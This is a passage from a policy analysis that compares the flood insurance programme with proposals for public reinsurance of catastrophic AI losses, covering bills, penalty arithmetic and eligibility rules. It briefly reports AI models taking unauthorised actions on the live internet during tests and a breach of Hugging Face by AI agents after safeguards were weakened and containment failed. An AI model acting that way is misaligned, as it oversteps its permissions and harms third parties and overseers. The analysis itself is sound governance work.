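That average is a poor guide to how much any one town cut its losses. Claims in Class 7 could be 18% lower because every town cut its losses by 18%, or because half cut them by 36% and the rest did nothing. The national figures would be the same in both cases, and every town would get the same 15% discount. A county that kept poor permit records after a hurricane could easily be among those that did nothing.

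A town's own claims would also rarely show how well it is protected. If a town has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year, the chance of having none in the 23 years that Gourevitch and Pinter studied is 0.99²³, or about 79%. Most such towns would have had no severe flood to test their drains and floor heights, so one would expect low claims whether or not they were well protected.

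## Public reinsurance for AI losses and how far the comparison holds

The United States has no public reinsurance for extreme losses from AI. Since 2025, several researchers and insurers have proposed it, usually with safety requirements attached.

Private cover for AI losses is limited. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its rival Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright dispute. Ordinary insurers are also pulling back, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of their requests to exclude AI from business policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat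 with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, while older policies that don't mention AI may cover still others.

### The proposals

Several proposals start from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which set up layered cover for nuclear accidents. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear regulator. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners contribute to a pool of more than $16 billion. The federal government backs both layers.

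*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) adapts this structure. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme losses. To qualify, developers would have to meet criteria that could change with the technology. This resembles the flood programme's eligibility gate, and Stetler counts flood reinsurance among the precedents. The approach is meant to avoid brittle regulation, but attaching a rule to insurance doesn't by itself keep the rule up to date. For example, FEMA's central elevation requirement dates from 1973.

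CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop but phase it in, starting with a national database of AI incidents and a survey of which losses insurers exclude. The law would also have to define an AI catastrophe in advance, set a minimum loss and name the official who certifies that an event qualifies. Otherwise the courts may have to decide whether an event is covered. The drug company Merck fought its insurers until January 2024 over about $1.4 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, because they argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied.

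The same paper recommends that governments license private verifiers to check AI systems against measurable standards. The non-profit Fathom developed this idea and paid for the paper. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2007–08 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence and that, under the state bills, their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. Those rules limit conflicts of interest, but a developer could still drop a strict verifier for a lenient one. Communities in the Community Rating System cannot do that, because FEMA chooses and pays the contractor that scores them.

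*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a more tentative proposal from the insurance industry, favours a mutual insurer owned by the developers it covers, with the government covering losses the mutual could not pay. In return, the government could demand security measures, transparency and contributions to the cost. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. His co-authors come from insurers, universities and AI developers, and not all of them endorse every claim.

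CSIS credits this report with sketching an AI scheme that has about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, but the report doesn't propose those figures. The $500 million is the first layer of nuclear cover, and the report puts the nuclear industry's layer above it at about $13 billion. "Low tens of billions" is its estimate of the largest AI catastrophe that private markets could bear, and only under strain. Its diagram of AI cover is illustrative. Nobody in this debate has yet calculated how large each layer should be.

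The figures still illustrate how layers work. Suppose an AI system causes $60 billion of damage, for which its developer is liable. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, an industry pool pays the next $20 billion, and the government pays the remaining $39.5 billion. The government would bear about two-thirds of the loss and would therefore have good reason to care how the developer had behaved.

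### Bills and laws

In August 2026, CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a backstop, and none of the federal or state measures it described would create one. That appears to have still been the case in October.

The most developed federal text is the Great American AI Act, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as a bipartisan draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It would require developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed verifier to review them every six months. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A reinsurance scheme could use these inspections and penalties, but CSIS describes no public insurance in the draft.

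Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state license up to five verifiers from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and developers or users whose systems pass gain some advantage in court, but not insurance. Illinois and New York require audits of frontier developers, which build the most capable models, but do not license the auditors.

The federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program might pay for a few AI losses. It covers cyberattacks that the Treasury Secretary certifies as terrorism, so an attack carried out with AI could qualify, but an accident at an AI developer would not. China has gone further in official policy. In March 2026, four government bodies called for a national system of risk reserves to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, mainly to speed up their adoption.

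### The case against a public scheme

CSIS reports that insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect private AI cover to develop without government help. Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and a separate cyber insurance market emerged after insurers began excluding cyber losses. Several companies started selling AI cover in 2025 and 2026, though the specialist policies typically cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

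CSIS answers that if the optimists are right, a backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. But private insurers could handle everyday AI losses well and still be unable to pay for a catastrophe. A government promise can also encourage risk-taking before it costs anything. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay.

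Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would make AI developers safer. According to CSIS, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Insurers set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They may even have helped finance criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require standardised incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

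A public reinsurer would not have to compete for customers, so it could avoid the pressure that weakened cyber insurers' requirements. But FEMA also faced little competition, and it still rarely penalised communities that broke its rules, mainly because it had too few staff, faced political pressure and was reluctant to hurt residents. A public AI scheme could face all three problems.

In a separate reply to the sceptics, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) argues that insurers can price rare disasters with little data if they cover them knowingly. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 per year of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, whereas a government estimate of one in 20,000 did not. The example is impressive, but a reactor changes little from year to year, and Trout accepts that the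 speed of change in AI is a real problem. He also agrees with the sceptics that insurance will not govern AI well without help from public policy.

Capital markets could supply some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put money into a fund and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. In return, developers pay them every year, and developers with better scores on an independent safety index pay less. The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of the fund a year and demand a further four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

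yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the fund

If five developers paid $10 million each, their $50 million would support a fund of roughly $350 million to $500 million, less than 1% of the $60 billion loss in the example. The bonds could still be useful, because the price investors demanded would show how risky they thought each developer was.

### The two settings compared

The flood programme and a public AI scheme would both offer cover in return for compliance, but the table shows how much else differs.

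| Feature | Flood programme | Public AI reinsurance | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complies and who holds the cover | Local governments comply, while property owners hold policies | Developers would do both | A penalty would reach the party that broke the rules |
| Number to supervise | More than 22,000 communities | About a dozen developers | One agency could examine all of them every year |
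| Who writes the standard | FEMA | Largely the developers themselves | Developers could set themselves an easy test |
| Whether inspectors can see compliance | They can measure a floor's height | They can test only a sample of a model's behaviour | A pass proves less |
| How often losses occur | Some communities flood every year | No AI disaster on the scale of the $60 billion example has occurred | Claims cannot yet show whether the rules work |
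| How fast the standard ages | Revising a map commonly takes three to five years | AI abilities change within months | An approval may soon describe an outdated system |
| How far one failure spreads | A storm hits one region | One faulty model could harm customers everywhere | Many large claims could arrive together |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies that have published policies for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It noted that new laws increasingly build on these policies. Because each company wrote its own, this is like letting every town in the flood programme choose its own base flood elevation.

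Testing a model's behaviour also leaves more doubt than measuring a floor's height. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to CSIS. Failures that common are easy to find, but a model that misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs would have about an 89% chance (0.999¹²²) of getting through 122 independent runs without a failure. It would then probably fail repeatedly once customers had used it many thousands of times.

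The standard would also need frequent revision. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length would nearly triple in the six months a community is given to adopt a new flood map. They also report that three companies provide the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

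### Who pays when cover is withdrawn

An AI developer that broke the rules would lose its own cover, unlike a town that approves floors built too low, so the developer would have a much more direct reason to comply.

Victims could lose even more in the same $60 billion disaster, for example if the developer has $15 billion of assets and losing eligibility ends all three layers of its cover.

| Who bears the $60 billion loss | Cover in force | Cover withdrawn |
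|---|---|---|
| Private insurer | $0.5 billion | – |
| Industry pool | $20 billion | – |
| Federal government | $39.5 billion | – |
| Developer | – | $15 billion |
| Victims | – | $45 billion |

The developer would be ruined, and its victims would still bear three-quarters of the loss. The threat stops growing once the damage reaches $15 billion, because the company has nothing more to lose. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, losing cover costs the developer an expected $150 million a year, while its victims face an expected loss of $450 million.

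Even the $150 million may influence the company less than it should. Trout argues that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and that AI developers are under intense pressure to put new abilities ahead of safety. Their executives might accept a 1% chance of ruin to keep up with competitors.

If the law made insurance compulsory, as Stetler proposes, a developer that lost its cover might have to stop operating. That would be a powerful penalty, but shutting down one of the three main providers would also interrupt service to thousands of businesses that had broken no rule. The agency would then have to choose between doing little and harming bystanders, as FEMA does with a large town.

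Many business customers would have uncovered losses even if the developer were insured. A flood policy pays the homeowner for damage whoever is at fault, but liability insurance pays only what the developer legally owes. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other providers use similar terms. A business that paid $200,000 in fees over that period and lost $5 million could recover at most $200,000, with exceptions such as copyright claims. Reinsuring the developer's insurer would not raise that limit. To cover the rest, the customer would need its own insurance, which may exclude AI losses.

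### Judging the rules without losses

Researchers disagree about how much the ratings reduce losses, even with 23 years of flood claims to study. Rules meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would be much harder to test.

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere in the industry is 1% a year, and that good safety rules would halve it to 0.5%. Over the same 23 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be:

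- without effective rules, 0.99²³, or about 79%
- with effective rules, 0.995²³, or about 89%.

A long period without a catastrophe is likely whether or not the rules are effective. Someone who initially gave the rules a 50% chance of being effective would raise that to only about 53% after 23 years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would not prove the rules ineffective either, since one could happen under good rules.

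Data on smaller incidents are the obvious substitute and would be useful for routine cover. Trout and colleagues combined published incidents, lawsuits and company disclosures and found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by more than 80% over the period. The data cover only three years and probably miss many failures inside companies. More importantly for reinsurance, they don't show how large the worst losses might be. The damage from a rare cyberattack could grow even as chatbots invent fewer refund policies each year.

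Deliberate tests can help, and Trout points out that stress-testing an AI system is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant. An agency could learn whether a safeguard stops the attacks that testers try, but it would still have to judge how well those attacks represented a real disaster. After a flood, by contrast, it can see directly whether water reached the floor.

### Which flood findings apply

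A public AI reinsurer would also struggle to impose severe penalties, probably more than the flood programme does. FEMA backed down from withdrawing Lee County's discount, and the largest AI developers matter to far more people than Lee County does, so an agency would find it hard to withdraw their cover.

An AI company can publish a sound safety policy and fail to follow it, just as a town can adopt a sound flood ordinance and ignore buildings whose floors are lower than it requires. If developers could earn a discount by collecting points, they would have the same reason as towns to pick the ones that are cheapest to earn.

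Cheap cover alone may attract few members. The flood programme grew quickly only after Congress tied it to mortgages. Large technology companies can decline public cover more easily than a town could because they can insure themselves, as Trout notes Google and Microsoft already do through subsidiaries. A voluntary scheme might therefore miss the developers whose failures would do the most damage.

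A public AI reinsurer could also charge too little. Congress kept many flood premiums below what the risk warranted. An AI reinsurer would face similar pressure from a favoured industry and would know much less about the correct price.

The evidence that flood rules reduce losses is much weaker support for an AI scheme, because the Florida results support raising houses, not safety conditions in general. FEMA's shortage of inspectors is also a weaker warning, because there are so few AI developers to check. The Great American AI Act draft would give the federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. A tenth of that would provide more than $800,000 for each of twelve developers, while federal support for state flood staff is about $660 per community. Finding enough experts could be harder than paying them.

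AI differs from flood insurance in two ways. FEMA knows what to measure but lacks the staff to measure it everywhere, while an AI agency could visit every developer and still not know which measurements predict a disaster. Credit for an old riverside park also still makes sense, because the park keeps houses out of the floodplain, but if a developer has replaced the model it tested last year, continued credit for those tests would reward it for the safety of a system that is no longer used.

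## Eligibility rules for AI developers that answer the flood programme's failures

A public AI reinsurer could adopt five rules to avoid the flood programme's main failures. Most are inferences from the flood record, but parts of them appear in three recent proposals, none of which is law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) succeeded the Great American AI Act draft. It keeps the draft's six-monthly reviews by licensed verifiers, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill has no insurance provisions, and it was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

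*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judged their safety would lose money by judging it wrongly. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes requiring the leading developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them could not pay for.

| Flood failure | Rule for AI developers | Where the rule comes from |
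|---|---|---|
| Missed inspections | Cover lapses unless a reviewer finishes a funded review by a fixed date | Inference; the FRONTIER Act requires reviews but does not tie them to insurance |
| Weak checks after disasters | A serious incident triggers a new review before renewal | Inference; Weil proposes reassessment after major changes |
| Discretionary penalties | Penalties take effect on set dates unless an official publishes reasons to waive them | Inference |
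| Penalties that hit bystanders | The scheme still pays victims, but the developer bears or repays more of the loss | Friedman proposes repayment; the higher retention is an inference |
| Credit for paperwork | Discounts apply only while the developer meets the minimum, and only for measures shown to reduce risk | Inference; Weil and CSIS favour lower premiums for safer developers, without these two limits |

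### Reviews with a deadline

When FEMA failed to visit a high-risk community for a decade, residents kept their insurance, so nobody outside the agency had much reason to complain. If public AI cover ended every 30 June unless a reviewer had finished a report that year, the developer would demand the review. A levy on premiums could pay for it. Even at the FRONTIER Act's pace of two reports a year, a dozen developers would need 24 reviews a year, compared with the 4,000 annual flood audits that FEMA has estimated.

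This rule could punish a developer for the agency's delays, just as the 2025 government shutdown stopped flood policy renewals even in well-run communities. A developer that had handed over its records on time should get one extension of, say, 60 days, which the agency would have to announce publicly. With unlimited extensions, the agency could keep postponing reviews, much as the flood programme missed its visits. The levy would also keep reviewers working during a shutdown, if Congress let the agency spend it without annual approval.

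A shortage of reviewers would be harder to fix. The FRONTIER Act is evidently designed with one in mind, because developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with room for them. GAO would report annually on whether there were enough verifiers.

A deadline may also lead reviewers to check less so that they finish on time. The FRONTIER Act does little to discourage this, since it would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct. Under Weil's plan, the insurer would have an incentive to check carefully, because it would do the checks or hire someone to do them, and would pay claims if they missed something. But he accepts that this incentive doesn't work for the most extreme losses, which would bankrupt the insurer anyway. A public reinsurer would cover those losses,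 so the agency should choose the reviewers itself, as FEMA chose the contractor for the Community Rating System.

### Checks after an incident

FEMA's checks were weakest in the weeks after a flood. After a serious AI incident, a public reinsurer could refuse to renew the developer's cover until a reviewer had re-examined the developer. The reinsurer would need reviewers who had no part in the emergency response. It should also require the developer to keep the model involved and its activity logs, which could otherwise easily be lost. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

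The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts as one even if nobody is hurt. But the bill says only that the official in charge "may" order a new assessment, which gives that official the same discretion FEMA had. The bill is firmer with verifiers, who must file a new report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

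Weil would have insurers reassess a developer after a large change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights (the numbers anyone needs to run it). The existing policy would still cover ordinary updates. Without a limit like this, reviewers would have to start again every few weeks.

A developer that knows a report will trigger a review may decide that an incident wasn't serious enough to report. Something similar has happened in cyber insurance. In some cases, according to Trout, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

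Concealing an incident would therefore have to leave a developer worse off than the review would. If a developer hid an incident and the same fault later caused a disaster, the scheme could recover from the developer whatever it paid to victims. Near misses could go to a separate, confidential database. CSIS proposes one based on the US aviation system, to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year in return for limited protection from enforcement.

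### Penalties that take effect on set dates

FEMA must suspend a community that misses the deadline for adopting its rules, but it can put off penalising poor enforcement for years. An AI scheme could set dates for both the suspension and the penalties. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that discovering a risk is different from acting on it. For AI systems that developers use internally, he similarly proposes committing everyone to a response in advance, drawing on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

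The FRONTIER Act already sets dates for the paperwork that follows a critical review. The later steps in this table are illustrative and inferred from the flood programme's record.

| Time after the review | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Developer tells the verifier how it will fix the problems | FRONTIER Act |
| Up to 7 days later | Verifier says whether the fixes are adequate | FRONTIER Act |
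| 30 days | Developer reports to the Commerce Department | FRONTIER Act |
| 90 days | Premium surcharge begins | Inference |
| 180 days | Cover lapses | Inference |

The bill also keeps the draft's daily fines, which could reach $365 million for a violation that lasts a year, but the Attorney General does not have to seek them. Under the verification duties, developers can be fined for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file a response, but not for failing to make the repairs it recommends. However, a separate clause penalises developers that break their own published safety policies.

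The formula used earlier for a town council shows why the dates matter. Suppose a developer pays a $100 million premium and would have to spend $30 million a year to meet the safety requirements. If it doesn't, reviewers have a 50% chance of noticing (p = 0.5), and officials penalise one in five of the failures they know about (q = 0.2). The penalty is a 25% surcharge, or $25 million. Ignoring the rules then costs the developer an expected

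0.5 × 0.2 × $25 million = $2.5 million a year

so it saves $27.5 million by not complying.

If the surcharge always took effect, q would be 1 and the expected cost would be $12.5 million, which is still too low. The surcharge would have to reach 60% before compliance paid. Suppose instead that the cover lapses by default and is worth $80 million a year more to the developer than the premium. The expected cost is then 0.5 × 1 × $80 million, or $40 million, so the developer complies.

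It will comply only if it believes officials will let the cover lapse. If w is the chance that they waive the lapse, the expected cost is p × (1 − w) × $80 million.

| Chance of a waiver | Expected cost if reviewers notice half of failures | If they notice 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $64 million |
| 25% | $30 million | $48 million |
| 50% | $20 million | $32 million |
| 75% | $10 million | $16 million |
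| 90% | $4 million | $6.4 million |

If the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, the developer stops complying once it expects officials to waive more than a quarter of lapses. After FEMA backed down in Lee County, a large Florida county could reasonably put the chance of a waiver much higher than a quarter. Better reviews would let officials be more lenient, since at 80% detection they could waive half of all lapses and the developer would still comply.

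Waivers would therefore need limits, such as expiring after 90 days unless an official published new reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, final emergency orders that stop or restrict a dangerous model similarly end after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary makes a new written finding. A developer would lose its cover if officials did not renew its waiver, whereas under the bill their inaction frees the developer from the order.

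A fixed timetable may just move the discretion to an earlier stage, because a reviewer may hesitate to record a failure that could end a company's cover. In the example, p would only have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.375 for the developer to stop complying. Starting with a surcharge makes a failing report less drastic, and the agency could send a second reviewer to recheck some of the developers that passed. It could also offer a quick hearing, so that a developer would not lose its cover because of a reviewer's mistake. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Secretary 30 days to hear and decide a developer's challenge to a provisional emergency order, and a hearing of that length would fit easily between the surcharge and the lapse.

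### Paying victims and charging the developer

In the earlier $60 billion disaster, withdrawing cover left the victims with most of the loss. The scheme could instead pay them in full and then recover all of the $15 billion the developer has.

| Who bears the $60 billion loss | Cover withdrawn | Victims paid, developer charged |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Private insurer | – | $0.5 billion |
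| Industry pool | – | $20 billion |
| Federal government | – | $24.5 billion |
| Victims | $45 billion | – |

The developer loses the same amount either way, so it has just as much reason to comply. FEMA has no comparable choice when it suspends a town, because the people who lose their insurance are also the ones whose houses may flood.

Friedman suggests that when other developers pay on the responsible firm's behalf, the firm should treat the money as a loan and repay it over time. At $1.5 billion a year, the firm would repay $15 billion, before interest, in ten years without having to close. He thinks the cleanest way to discourage recklessness is to use up the firm's own money first. But he warns that this could be a mistake if the firm is close to a safety breakthrough, or if less scrupulous companies would acquire its staff and technology.

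Taxpayers would still pay $24.5 billion for a disaster at a company that had broken the rules. They might well pay anyway, since Trout and colleagues argue that the government cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a catastrophe. A more awkward problem is that a government waiting to be repaid $15 billion would want the developer to keep growing, and might go easy on it at the next review. Friedman's loans would be repaid to the industry's collective fund, so the agency that runs the reviews would at least not be the creditor.

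### Discounts for safer developers

Lee County kept its flood discount while FEMA was finding serious faults in its permit files. A public AI reinsurer could prevent a similar lapse by stopping all of a developer's discounts on the day a reviewer recorded that it had failed to meet the minimum requirements. The reinsurer could also refuse credit for safety policies, training courses and published reports unless someone had shown that they reduced risk.

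There may then be no discounts to give, because nobody can yet show that any measure makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Weil offers a partial answer, arguing that better protection against model theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce ordinary losses as well as extreme ones. His example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI's agents. The breach involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, and he expects the same weaknesses to matter in far worse disasters.

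That is plausible for containment but not for every measure that reduces claims. A filter that stops a chatbot from inventing refund policies could save an insurer a lot of money without making a catastrophe less likely. Developers should therefore earn discounts based on evidence from ordinary incidents only if the faults behind those incidents could also lead to a disaster.

The scheme could also begin without discounts. Trout reports that cyber insurance is profitable overall, and attributes this to pricing based on simple indicators of risk, such as a company's size, its industry and how widely it has deployed its systems. Premiums set this way don't reward careful developers, but they rise as a developer takes on more risky activity, and they would give developers no reason to collect easy points.

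### Whether developers should have to buy cover

The largest AI developers may have even less reason to join a voluntary scheme than communities had before the 1973 Act.

If the $60 billion disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, insuring the whole loss would cost $600 million a year at a premium equal to the expected loss. Only $150 million of that would protect the developer's own assets, and the rest would protect people outside the company. Weil therefore expects developers to buy too little catastrophe cover unless the law makes them buy enough.

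Two proposals for compulsory insurance differ in what developers would have to insure. Weil would require cover only for losses that private insurers could afford to pay, and would rely on shared liability and public backstops above that level. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, prefers a requirement aimed at catastrophes, met through a specialised insurer or one that developers own jointly. He would not let a developer use its own insurance subsidiary, because the subsidiary would be too dependent to check its parent. A public reinsurer would need a similar requirement for the insurance beneath its own cover, since a developer insured only by itself would have no outside insurer monitoring its conduct.

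The 1973 Act did not require communities to join the flood programme, but it withheld federal finance from flood-prone land in those that stayed out. A close equivalent for AI would deny federal contracts to uninsured developers. This would have little effect on developers with few government customers, whereas a direct requirement to insure would reach every developer.

But if Congress can order developers to buy insurance, it can also order them to meet safety standards. Congress attached building rules to flood insurance in 1968 because states and localities controlled land use. It faces no such obstacle with AI developers, and the FRONTIER Act would impose reviews on them without involving insurance. The main argument for compulsory insurance is therefore that it would help compensate victims whose losses exceeded the developer's assets, which a safety law alone would not do. If public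 reinsurance is meant to cover the developers that could cause losses that large, compulsory insurance looks like the necessary counterpart to the 1973 reform.

Congress would also have to make a compulsory insurance law compatible with the FRONTIER Act. Under the Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order, unless another law expressly referred to the section containing this rule. The insurance law would probably need such a reference if it required developers to stop work when they lost cover after a dangerous incident.

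### A developer the government cannot drop

A lapse in cover has much harsher consequences when insurance is compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, a developer without cover could keep operating, and its customers might notice nothing unless a disaster occurred. If the law required cover, a lapse could shut down the developer's service, which the government might be using.

A lapse in a voluntary scheme might therefore be easier to impose than the suspension of a large community, where residents feel the loss at once. If cover were compulsory, a lapse would probably be harder to impose. When FEMA suspends one county, more than 22,000 other communities remain in the flood programme. But the three main AI providers account for 80% of business deployments. If they had equal shares and paid into the industry pool in proportion, dropping one would cut a $20 billion pool by about 27%, to less than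 $15 billion.

Officials might drop only small developers. FEMA suspended Logan County, which had about 30 policies, and took the discount from Fort Myers Beach but not from the much larger Lee County. A similar pattern in AI would excuse the companies whose failures could do the most damage.

The developer may also expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, even if it has no cover. In the $80 million example, if the developer thinks the chance of rescue is 50%, the lapse costs it about half as much, just as it would with a 50% chance of a waiver. The government could weaken this expectation by guaranteeing payments to victims without promising to save the company.

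For the largest developers, smaller penalties that officials would actually impose may work better than a lapse. Suppose the 25% surcharge takes effect automatically, and the developer's retention also rises from $0.5 billion to $5 billion until it complies. With a 1% yearly chance of a disaster, the extra $4.5 billion of exposure would cost it an average of $45 million a year.

| Automatic penalty | Yearly cost once imposed | Expected cost with p = 0.5 |
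|---|---|---|
| 25% surcharge | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| Higher retention | $45 million | $22.5 million |
| Both | $70 million | $35 million |

Together, the two penalties have an expected cost above the $30 million needed to comply, and no customer loses a service. The developer would have to set aside the $5 billion in advance, or it might be unable to pay when the disaster came. Its executives would also have to take the risk seriously. If they treated a 1% chance as 0.5%, the expected cost of both penalties would fall to $23.75 million and they would stop complying. Raising the surcharge to 37.5% would bring the total back to $30 million, because the company has to pay the surcharge whatever its executives believe about the risk.

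If a developer broke the rules, the agency could also keep covering its existing models but refuse to cover new ones. Businesses could then keep using the systems they already had. But AI models become outdated quickly, so customers would soon want the new ones and press the agency to cover them. Government departments could make it easier for the agency to refuse by keeping contracts with at least two developers, so that their own work would not depend on the one that had broken the rules.
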